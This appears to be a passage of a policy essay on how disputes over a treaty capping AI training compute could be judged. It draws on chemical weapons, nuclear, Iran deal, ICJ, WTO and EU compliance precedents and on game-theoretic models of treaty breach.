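The deal also gave Iran and the inspectors 14 days to agree on access to a suspicious site. If they failed, five of the eight members of the Joint Commission could decide the matter within 7 days, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. The four Western governments and the European Union held five votes, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

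The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not press it to a conclusion. That August, the United States tried to trigger the return of sanctions. The attempt failed, and 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council objected or declined to support it, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant.

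On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom asked the Security Council to restore UN sanctions on Iran, seven weeks before their option to do so expired. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No agreement followed. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

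Russia, China and Iran called the move legally void. They argued that the three Europeans had not exhausted the dispute procedure, that they had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023, and that the crisis began with the American withdrawal. The complaint about procedure has some merit, since the Europeans relied on a referral more than five years old and did not repeat the steps. But the Security Council's resolution let any participant give notice, and the Europeans had spent years discussing Iran's breaches with it. The reversed veto restored the legal duty to apply UN sanctions, but Russia and China have refused to treat them as binding.

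### A council that answers to a court

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on aviation, disputes go first to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 36 member governments. A member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice under this treaty in 2025.

Australia and the Netherlands used this procedure against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. They filed the case in March 2022. Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew from the case in June 2024. In May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, the first time it had ruled on the merits of a dispute between its members. Russia, which denies responsibility, appealed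 to the Court that September.

Judges can overturn a biased ruling, which answers part of the complaint that governments are unfit to decide legal questions. But under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court has ruled. Russia thus gained more time after a case that had already lasted three years. An AI treaty could allow the same appeal but keep its own council's order in force until the judges rule.

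### Who can block a decision

| Body and decision | Votes needed | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Council, challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three quarters of all members object | No, and it may not vote |
| OPCW Council, finding or demand | Two thirds of all members | Not alone; 14 members can |
| OPCW Conference, suspension of rights | Consensus, failing which two thirds of those voting | Not alone |
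| IAEA Board, non-compliance | Majority of those voting for or against | Not alone |
| Iran deal, access to a site | Five of eight participants | No |
| Iran deal, return of UN sanctions | Automatic unless the Security Council votes to continue relief | No |
| ICAO Council, dispute between states | Majority of all members | No, but an appeal suspends the ruling |
| UN Security Council, new sanctions | Nine of 15, with no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
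| Scher and colleagues, inspection of a site | Consensus of the United States and China | Yes, if it is one of the two |

The rules that worked against a determined opponent put a decision into effect unless governments actively stopped it. Under an ordinary vote, a government that would rather not take sides can abstain, which helps the accused. Under the OPCW's inspection rule or the last step of the Iran deal, abstaining helps the accuser instead.

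### Facts from inspectors, decisions from governments

The best argument for this model is that it separates fact-finding from judging compliance, two jobs that need different people. Inspectors can report what a sample contains or how long a machine ran without having to accuse anyone of breaking international law. Trapp writes that the convention's negotiators saw the judgement on compliance as political, with the Council at its centre. Only governments can stop exports or impose sanctions. A government that has voted for a finding will find it awkward to do nothing afterwards, whereas a judge can issue a ruling that no government is ready to enforce.

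A council can also adjust its response. When the United States and Russia were about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, the members negotiated for more than a year. They decided to require detailed plans, regular reports and visits to the destruction sites. They did not punish anyone or move the deadline, which would have made the delay lawful. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. This is the model's best result with great powers, although both were willing to destroy their weapons and were only late in doing so.

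Critics reply, with plenty of evidence, that members vote by alliance, whatever the inspectors report. Russia, China and Iran voted against suspending Syria after investigators had blamed its air force for chemical attacks. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium, and the Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Defenders of the decision pointed out that South Korea had reported itself and that the quantities were tiny, but an American adversary might still have fared worse.

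Even so, alliances do not explain every vote. Russia and China abstained on Iran in September 2005 and voted five months later to report it to the Security Council. By 2025 they were voting against resolutions that raised similar complaints. Iran's record had not improved, but Russia's and China's relations with the West had collapsed. A council's findings therefore depend partly on relations between the great powers, as the work of the American and Soviet commissions did. But a council can still reach a decision after those relations break down, provided that enough other governments vote for it.

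A council's culture matters as much as its rules. The OPCW's council could vote from the beginning, but for about 15 years it decided almost everything by consensus and postponed whatever it couldn't agree on. Trapp cites one observer who called this a "culture of deferral". An AI council that got used to consensus in its quiet years would find its first contested vote much harder.

### Inspectors at A's data centre

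Suppose the treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP had a 41-member council and the OPCW's rules. If B sent its question through the council, it could wait up to 12 days for A's answer that the extra 6 x 10^23 FLOP went to synthetic data. B could instead request an inspection at once, which would go ahead unless 31 members objected within 12 hours. Allowing for travel and four days of argument over the site's boundary, inspectors might be inside within about a week.

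The boundary rule would need to change, because four days is enough time to delete computing logs. The delay matters less when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, which leaves traces. A should have to freeze its records when it receives the request, and the inspectors should be able to copy them before anyone discusses which rooms to open. A could still keep the model itself from the inspectors, since the logs and the saved stages of the training run would show what the chips had been doing.

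Their report might lead to three quite different votes:

- If more than 2 x 10^23 of the extra FLOP had gone into adjusting the new model, the run broke the cap even on A's reading. The finding should then stand automatically unless three quarters of the members reject it.
- If all of it had gone into generating data, the members would be voting on the meaning of "training". A would be safe with 14 sympathetic or hesitant governments, and both sides would probably lobby for votes on grounds that had little to do with the word. Here the ICAO appeal is useful, because the Court could settle the meaning for everyone.
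- If A turned the team away, the members would have only the refusal to vote on.

For the penalty, negotiators could borrow the Iran deal's last step. A's right to import advanced chips would lapse 30 days after a complaint reached the Council, unless the members voted to continue it. Under that rule alone, any one government could cut off a rival on thin evidence, and the parties would argue about who was entitled to start the 30 days, as the parties to the Iran deal did in 2020 and 2025. Both problems would be dealt with if the 30 days started only when the inspectors found in writing that the run had exceeded the cap or that A had refused access.

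This would be a serious threat to a country that buys its chips abroad. It would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, or to China, which is building up its own production.

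## Will rival powers let outsiders judge a security treaty?

Before proposing that judges, arbitrators or a council rule on suspected breaches, a negotiator needs to know whether the United States or China would accept a ruling it disagreed with about its most advanced AI. Both countries, like the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council, have had many chances to accept outside judgement on weapons and other military matters, and have nearly always refused or left themselves a way out.

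### Who accepts the Court in advance

The optional clause applies only between states that have both accepted it. Iceland became the 75th to accept it in February 2026, as Karsu (2026) reported in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*. That is 39 percent of the UN's members. In 1934, under the Court's predecessor and with far fewer states in existence, the share was 86 percent, according to Vermeer and Akande.

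Many of the 75 states have limited their acceptance. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, found at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations that preceded Iceland's. Vermeer and Akande counted 16 states that had excluded disputes about armed conflict or other military matters. Iceland has no army, and its declaration, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Iceland* (2026), has no military exception.

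Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. France and the United States withdrew theirs. China's Nationalist government made one in 1946, which the People's Republic disowned in 1972, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one. Vermeer and Akande found that refusal to accept the court's jurisdiction correlated somewhat more closely with military power than with wealth. When they wrote in 2019, none of the four biggest military spenders (the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Russia) had accepted it, and India, the fifth, had accepted it but excluded disputes over hostilities.

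### How three powers reacted to lawsuits

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its open-air nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes about national defence, but the two governments also relied on a general settlement treaty from 1928. In June the judges told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory. France refused to appear and went ahead with that summer's tests. On 10 January 1974 it terminated its declaration, according to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, and it also withdrew from the 1928 treaty. France later announced that it would test only underground, and the judges closed the case because they regarded this promise as binding. Australia and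 New Zealand got most of what they wanted, but the Court lost its general jurisdiction over France.

The American withdrawal began before the judges had ruled. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming rebels, Washington amended its declaration to exclude disputes with Central American states. The change was to take effect immediately, although the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of termination. In November the judges held it to the six months and accepted the case. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985, and on 7 October it gave notice that it was ending its declaration altogether.

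The United States got little protection from the careful wording of its declaration, which excluded disputes under treaties with many parties unless every party affected by the decision joined the case. The judges therefore did not apply the UN Charter, but in 1986 they ruled against the United States under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

The United States has since also left older agreements that let the Court hear disputes. It left a protocol on consular disputes after Germany and Mexico won cases against it about their nationals on death row. In October 2018 it announced the end of a 1955 friendship treaty with Iran, a few hours after the Court issued interim measures under that treaty. It also left a protocol on diplomatic disputes, which Palestine had just used to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

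Britain narrowed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after winning a case there about nuclear disarmament. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, accused the nuclear-armed states of failing to negotiate disarmament. Of these, only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the optional clause. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and in October 2016 the president's casting vote ended it on the ground that Britain could not have known that it had a dispute with the Marshall Islands. Four months later a ministerial statement to Parliament, *International Court of Justice* (Duncan 2017), announced two new conditions. Other states must give Britain six months' notice before suing, and the Court may hear a case about nuclear weapons only if China, France, Russia and the United States also accept its jurisdiction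 in that case. Duncan argued that nobody could meaningfully judge British conduct in isolation.

Penny points out that the notice rule can also let a state escape a case. If the state demands six months' notice and can change its declaration with immediate effect, it can withdraw its consent before the six months are up. Canada acquired this combination in August 2023, two months after Iran sued it over state immunity. Penny concludes that Canada now seems to control whether anyone can sue it under the optional clause, and thinks the British declaration probably has no meaningful compulsory effect either. If he is right, the optional clause does not effectively bind any permanent member of the Security Council.

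Germany usually supports international courts, but it reacted to a security lawsuit much as Britain had. It had already excluded disputes about its forces abroad and military use of its territory. Nicaragua sued it anyway in March 2024 over arms supplies and other support for Israel, four weeks after reportedly sending a diplomatic note. In October 2025, Germany added a rule requiring notice before a lawsuit, as Poland had done the year before, according to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt 2026).

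### Fewer clauses in new treaties

Governments could instead accept the Court's jurisdiction one treaty at a time. The UN General Assembly recommended this in 1974, but few governments have done so since. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became the Court's president, said in a 1991 lecture course that states had concluded 13 treaties with such clauses in 1951, but only one or two a year since 1980. Fontanelli, who quotes her, found that new clauses have now almost disappeared. The last automatic ones include a 2012 clause on museum loans between Austria and Albania and one in the 2018 agreement that settled North Macedonia's name. Virtually all other clauses since 1994 have given states some way to avoid the Court.

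The treaties that applicants rely on most are therefore old. By the end of 2019 they had invoked the 1948 Genocide Convention 14 times. Fontanelli suspects a vicious circle, in which governments with few clauses to choose from stretch old ones to fit unforeseen disputes, and the states they sue become warier of signing new ones. The evidence is a correlation, and Fontanelli admits it does not show which trend drives the other.

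Russia's experience fits this account. In 1989 the Soviet Union accepted the Court's jurisdiction under six human rights treaties. One scholar remarked at the time that disputes with Moscow on these subjects were unlikely. Georgia and then Ukraine later sued Russia under the treaty against racial discrimination, and both suits arose from armed conflicts.

### What the security treaties provide

| Treaty | Procedure for disputes | Can one party sue another that objects? |
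|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Consultation (Article V) or a complaint to the Security Council (Article VI) | No |
| ABM Treaty, 1972; INF Treaty, 1987; New START, 2010 | A commission that decides by agreement | No |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, 1980 | Negotiation, then arbitration or the Court (Article 17) | Yes, unless one of them has opted out |
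| Conventions on nuclear accidents, 1986 | Consultation, then arbitration or the Court (Articles 11 and 13) | Yes, unless one of them has opted out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Negotiation, the treaty's own bodies, or the Court by mutual consent (Article XIV) | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996, not in force | Much the same (Article VI) | No |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention, 2005 | Negotiation, then arbitration, then the Court (Article 23) | Yes, unless one of them has opted out |
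| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Negotiation or other peaceful means, with help from the parties' meeting (Article 11) | No |

No treaty in the table that limits states' own weapons lets one party sue another against its will. The treaties that do allow this mainly commit governments to cooperate against thieves, smugglers and terrorists or to help each other after accidents. A cap on AI training belongs with the weapons treaties, while a duty to report AI accidents is much closer to the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents.

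The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have copied the 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends unsettled disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the agency on those terms. The inspection agreements that non-nuclear states sign under the treaty also provide for arbitration with the agency, except over a finding by its Board that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material. Arbitrators can therefore settle disputes about how inspections work, but governments keep the most important judgement, which is whether material may have been diverted.

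Less powerful states also avoid judges. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its supporters chose not to include a strong clause on outside judgment, although they could have done so without alarming any of the states negotiating it.

### Security exceptions

Some treaties have compulsory dispute procedures but let states exclude security matters. Article 298 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a party to exclude disputes about military activities. All four permanent members of the UN Security Council that belong to the convention (Britain, China, France and Russia) have done so. US senators drafted a similar exclusion in case their country ever joined, and added that each state alone would decide which of its activities were military.

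Without such wording, judges decide whether the exception applies. The South China Sea arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at one reef, but they ruled on the island-building because China had called it civilian. In 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. The tribunal in Hamburg provisionally treated this as law enforcement and ordered Russia to release the ships and their crews, but the arbitrators who took over the case held in 2022 that the exception covered part of the incident. A government that wants the exception therefore has to describe its activity consistently. If A had always described its developer as a private company making a commercial product, it would struggle to call the training run military once B sued.

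Trade law has a looser rule. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or "other emergency in international relations". Ukraine used the WTO to challenge Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that a WTO panel could not review a government's view of its own security. The United States agreed with Russia on this point, though it otherwise sided with Ukraine.

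In April 2019 the panel rejected the argument. It held that the panel could decide whether an emergency existed, but that the government could largely choose its response as long as it acted in good faith. Russia won because the conflict with Ukraine clearly was an emergency.

In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Washington had justified the tariffs on security grounds, but the panels found no emergency to support that claim. The Biden administration replied that it would not let WTO panels decide about America's essential security and that the tariffs would stay. It then blocked the rulings by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear cases. Russia's tolerance of a review that it won is weak evidence. The American reaction is better evidence, because Washington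 rejected review even over tariffs that were mostly an economic matter. A ruling about frontier AI would be far more sensitive.

### Testing the explanations

Commentators usually give four reasons for this record, and the treaties offer a rough way to test them.

Governments may refuse to accept a court in advance because they cannot know who will sue them or over what. This explains the Canadian and German amendments well, and it would also explain why states reject broad court clauses but keep a few narrow ones. But New START had no court clause, even though it was about as narrow as a treaty can be, with two parties and a short list of weapons. Unpredictability therefore cannot be the main reason states refuse courts in arms control.

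Secrecy cannot fully explain why a government would accept inspectors but refuse judges. Governments do not want to show judges their weapons or intelligence, and this affects how they handle evidence. But the United States and Russia have let each other's inspectors count warheads on missiles, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must admit foreign inspectors to military sites suspected of violations. These inspections reveal more than most lawsuits would.

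**Loss of control.** Once a case starts, the accused government can no longer decide when it ends or settle it on its own terms. This explanation fits the table much better. The treaties that limit the great powers' weapons leave findings of breach to a commission or council where those powers have seats, or to the Security Council, where they have vetoes. The nuclear inspection agreements similarly exclude the Board's most serious findings from arbitration. The United States accepted binding trade rulings for more than two decades, but a government that loses a trade case can keep its policy and accept higher tariffs on its exports, so it gives up less control than it would under a weapons treaty.

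**Reciprocity.** A state that suspects cheating on an arms treaty can answer in kind or leave, as the United States left the INF Treaty, so it gains less from a court. On this view, court clauses should be most common in treaties where retaliating in kind makes no sense. Genocide is one such case, and the Genocide Convention is the treaty that applicants invoke most often. The theory also explains Britain's demand that all five nuclear powers come to court together or not at all.

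Loss of control and reciprocity best explain why rival powers resist outside judges in security treaties, and they have different consequences for AI. If A breaches an AI treaty, B cannot sensibly respond with a forbidden training run of its own, so it has more use for a judge than a party to a missile treaty does. But A would still dislike losing control of the case. B may therefore want a court in the same dispute where A is least willing to accept one.

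### What the scholars' models predict

*The Cost of Credibility* (2002), by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, offers an economic explanation for why governments might leave a court out of a treaty. In a contract case, the loser pays damages to the winner. When a state loses an international case, much of what it loses is reputation, which does not compensate the winner. Two governments drafting a treaty may therefore decide they are jointly better off without a court, even though they expect more breaches.

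In a simplified version of the argument, let p be the chance of a breach without a court clause and q the chance with one. Let H be the joint harm from a breach, meaning the victim's loss minus the violator's gain. Let S be the violator's loss from a ruling, and R the part of S that the victim recovers. The clause makes the parties better off only if (p − q) × H is greater than q × (S − R).

Suppose p is 20 percent, H is 100 and S − R is 40. If the clause cuts the chance of a breach to 15 percent, it prevents an expected harm of 5 but creates an expected waste of 6, so the parties should leave it out. If it cuts the chance to 10 percent, it prevents an expected harm of 10 and creates an expected waste of 4, so they should include it. The harm prevented equals the waste when the clause cuts the chance to a little over 14 percent.

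For an AI cap, H and S could both be enormous. A large H favours a court even if it deters only a few breaches. But a finding under Scher and colleagues' draft can end in military strikes, so a mistaken ruling could be a disaster for the accused. Negotiators who want outside judges may therefore have to make the consequences of a ruling milder. The model assumes that the parties care about their combined welfare, but rivals may count each other's losses as gains. In that case, the waste that worries Guzman partly disappears.

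In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?* (2007), political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The half with such provisions tended to involve harder problems, such as strong incentives to cheat or uncertainty about the future. By her logic, a treaty capping AI needs a dispute procedure. She also counted procedures much milder than a lawsuit, however, so her finding is consistent with the commissions and councils in the table.

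Scholars also disagree about how independent the judges should be. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), Eric Posner and John Yoo argued that tribunals work better when the disputing states appoint the members for each case, because those members stay close to what both governments can accept. They thought permanent judges tend to follow their own ideas of justice, and states then ignore or abandon their courts. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005) that the evidence for this was weak and that governments kept creating independent courts. In their view, independence makes a promise more credible, and states can limit that independence through appointments, jurisdiction and the power to reinterpret a treaty.

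The United States used the WTO's Appellate Body for years and later blocked it, so its record partly supports each side. A claims tribunal created in 1981 supports Posner and Yoo more clearly. Iran and the United States set it up to end the crisis over the American hostages in Tehran, with three Iranian, three American and three neutral members. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, but the tribunal decided thousands of claims and awarded Americans more than two billion dollars. Awards were paid from Iranian money already held in an account abroad, so the winners did not depend on Iran's goodwill. But those claims were about money, and neither this tribunal nor the WTO had to judge a state's weapons.

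### Clauses that survived

The nuclear security conventions are the best evidence that states will sometimes let outsiders judge matters close to security. The 1980, 1986 and 2005 texts in the table all let one party take another to arbitration or the Court, and most of their members have left those clauses in place. It probably helps that a state is bound unless it opts out when it joins. The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury instead binds only states that opt in, and Fontanelli found that only six of its 125 parties had accepted the Court or arbitration.

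The United States and China are again exceptions, having both opted out of the clauses on nuclear accidents and nuclear terrorism. The United States accepted the clause in the 1980 convention when it ratified the treaty, but opted out for disputes about an amendment it ratified in 2015. No one has brought a lawsuit under any of these clauses, so governments may tolerate them partly because they expect none.

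Russia did not opt out of a nearly identical clause in a sister treaty, the 1999 convention against financing terrorism, and Ukraine sued it in 2017. Russia defended the case to the end, even after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2024 the judges found that Russia had failed to investigate alleged offences, but they rejected most of Ukraine's other claims under that convention. The ruling did not affect the war.

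### What an AI treaty could ask for

Given this record, a clause letting any party sue the United States or China for exceeding the training cap would probably keep both out of the treaty. Negotiators could still ask for a court or tribunal to settle disputes about the meaning of defined terms, including "training", and about duties that resemble nuclear security cooperation, such as reporting AI accidents, licensing chip sales and sharing safety information. The clause should bind every party that does not opt out, since an opt-in clause would probably attract very few states.

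They could also adapt Britain's nuclear condition by letting either great power accept judgement on the cap itself, to take effect only once the other had done the same. Neither would then be open to judgement alone, and a later government in Washington or Beijing could accept without reopening the treaty.

Withdrawal rules deserve as much attention as the clause itself. A party should have to give twelve months' notice to cancel its consent, and cancelling should not affect cases already under way. Any warning required before a lawsuit should be much shorter, perhaps two weeks, to close the loophole that Penny describes. Vermeer and Akande add that the clauses states have abandoned were in separate protocols, bilateral treaties or general settlement treaties. They expect a clause inside a major treaty to last longer, because a state can't leave it without leaving the whole treaty. That tie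 would be dangerous in an AI treaty, since a government angry about one ruling might abandon the cap. If parties could opt out of the clause later, with the same twelve months' notice, that government could reject the judges while staying bound by the cap.

The security exception is the hardest part to draft. If each government could decide for itself that a training run was a matter of national security, it could avoid judgement on any run, because every frontier model has military uses. If judges could reject the claim, the great powers would probably opt out. American lawyers have suggested a compromise in the WTO cases, under which a panel may not review a security measure, but a country that loses trade because of it can still seek compensation without alleging a breach. An AI treaty could similarly let a government refuse judgement on security grounds, but with a consequence fixed in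 advance, such as losing access to the other parties' chips and cloud services until it agreed to an inspection.

If A were a middle power that had not opted out, B could then obtain a ruling on whether generating synthetic data counts as training. B probably could not if A and B were the United States and China, but other governments could bring the same question, and an answer from The Hague would make it harder for A to insist that its reading was the obvious one.

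## Are treaty breaches mistakes or choices?

A government that refuses to let a judge rule on its compliance may still accept help with a treaty it is struggling to keep. Whether help is the right response depends on why states break treaties, and scholars disagree about that.

### Why a breach might be a mistake

The managerial view comes mainly from the American lawyers Abram Chayes (the State Department's legal adviser under President Kennedy) and Antonia Handler Chayes (a senior Air Force official under President Carter). In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom violate treaties on purpose. Governments negotiate the text to suit their interests, officials follow existing rules because reopening every decision takes time, and most of them think the law binds their country. An official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade all the others.

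They did not claim to have proved this, and they doubted that anyone could. A statistician would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They thought the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, was just as hard to test. They chose their assumption because it is more useful to people who draft and run treaties.

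When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, lack of capacity or the time that change takes.

The American missile defence programme of the 1980s shows how far officials acting in good faith can stretch unclear wording. Congress held the Reagan administration to the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned testing the "components" of a space-based defence. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against internal rules, and according to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and devices often passed because of design limits that only the testers could see. Chayes and Chayes doubted that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A's lawyers could likewise clear a training run in good faith under rules that B has never read.

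A government's capacity to comply matters most when a treaty aims to change what companies do. Any government can refrain from exploding a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but cutting pollution takes laws, inspectors and money. Even rich countries can fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where export controls were presumably among the strictest in the world.

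Time lags explain other lapses, because a country that is still building a regulator can look like a violator on any given day.

They therefore recommended clearer rules, technical and financial help, and enough openness for each party to see what the others are doing. They had little faith in sanctions, which treaties seldom provide for and governments seldom use. They also thought a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers slightly over the speed limit. They expected parties to be stricter about security, but pointed out that the United States had accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations for years without leaving the treaties.

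However, tolerating a possible breach can encourage further ones. The Soviets built radars as far as 400 kilometres inside their border, arguably too far under the ABM Treaty. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to put its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, even further inland.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed what it proved. In their analogy, a school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has not. She counts about as many wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless, missing that her own district's orchestras may now be playing easier pieces. Governments similarly avoid signing treaties they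 expect to break.

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. By this measure, much of arms control was shallow. The SALT I agreement froze land-based missile launchers at their existing number but let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent. The treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s cut arsenals deeply with no special provisions for enforcement, which seems to support the managerial view. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to say what Moscow would have done without the treaties.

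A treaty capping training at 10^24 FLOP would be very deep, since leading developers already train far above that level. If Downs and colleagues are right, the good compliance record of shallow treaties is weak evidence that governments would keep to such a cap.

### The repeated game

The enforcement view is based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which the political scientist Dai describes as the main influence on research into international institutions since the mid-1980s. Two states repeatedly choose whether to comply or breach. If both comply, each gets R. If only one breaches, it gets T, which is more than R. If both breach, each gets P, which is less than R.

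Assume the harshest possible response, in which a single breach ends cooperation permanently. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the future, or how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. Complying for ever is worth R / (1 − w). Cheating is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + wP / (1 − w). Complying is at least as good if:

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

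| Treaty | T | R | P | Lowest weight on the future that keeps the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Deep | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Deep, and the cheating goes undetected until it has paid off for four rounds | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Deep, and the cheat keeps a lead worth 3 a round afterwards | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.833 |
| Deep, and the lead is worth 4 a round or more | 9 | 4 | 4 or more | None |

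A state that cheats on the shallow treaty gains 0.5 once and loses 2 in every later round, so even a short-sighted government complies. A state that cheats on the deep treaty gains 5 once and loses 3 in every later round. The deep treaty is better for both states, but they must care more about future rounds to keep it.

In a similar model of tariffs, Downs and colleagues used a weight of 0.95. The threat of only two rounds of retaliation could sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even endless retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, whatever the harm to the victim. A penalty based on how many FLOP a run went over the cap could therefore be much too small.

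A government with a weight of 0.95 would keep the treaty in every row of the table except the last. But these payoffs are invented, and the lead from a secret AI project might be worth far more than 9. If T were 100 in the deep treaty, the required weight would be 0.97.

The last row is the most worrying for AI. Retaliation works by leaving the cheat worse off, which it might not do to a state with a decisive lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a scenario in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute but cannot switch off each other's data centres. The great powers then have little to lose materially from a violation, and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain. B would therefore need to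 withhold something A still wants after the breach, or act before A has a decisive lead.

### Warships and oil tankers

Downs and colleagues' best security example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20 percent larger than announced. Shipyards don't exceed a planned size by that much by accident. The battleship *Yamato*, which they also cite, is a poor example, because Japan laid it down in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

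The American violations are less clear. The aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, although it was doubtful that the clause covered new conversions. A's argument about synthetic data likewise uses a gap in the text to explain an excess that A found convenient.

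Changing a rule can improve compliance, as it did with oil tankers. From 1954 until 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and crews routinely exceeded the limits by three to thirty times. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would not mix with oil. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

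Managerial scholars credit the new rule's transparency, because an inspector in port can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right, and neither transparency nor the penalty would have achieved much alone.

### Help and penalties in the European Union

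The political scientist Tallberg (2002) argues in *Paths to Compliance* that the two approaches work best together, and his main case is the European Union. The EU pays for adjustment in poorer regions, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear rules. Citizens and companies can complain to the European Commission, which first talks to the government informally. These talks clear up most of the misunderstandings. If the problem remains, the Commission sends a formal notice, then a reasoned legal opinion, and finally takes the government to the European Court of Justice.

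Between 1978 and 2000 the European Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states. Only 5,900 cases led to a reasoned opinion, and 1,737, or 11 percent of the original notices, reached the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the Court has also been able to fine a state that ignores a judgment. The Commission proposed fines in 21 cases between 1997 and 2000, from 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day, but the Court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

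The sequence also helps to separate mistakes from choices. A government that misunderstood a rule can correct itself after the first letter, but one that still refuses after receiving advice, time and a clear ruling is choosing not to comply. The consequences of refusing become more serious at each stage.

The figures cover only the violations that the Commission found, and a closed case does not always mean that conditions have changed in practice. EU members also depend on each other's markets, accept a common court and are not military rivals. The idea of an escalating sequence may transfer to an AI treaty, but the success rate probably won't.

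### What the statistics show

Statistical studies have not fully supported either theory. *Law and Order in the European Union*, which used multivariate analysis to separate the effects of several factors on treaty violations from 1978 to 2002, concludes that neither theory explains why some member states had more violations than others, and that part of the answer is how independent each government is of its own parliament. Other comparisons of member states partly support both theories. States with weak administrations broke EU rules more often, as the managerial view predicts, but so did politically powerful states, which have less to fear from the others.

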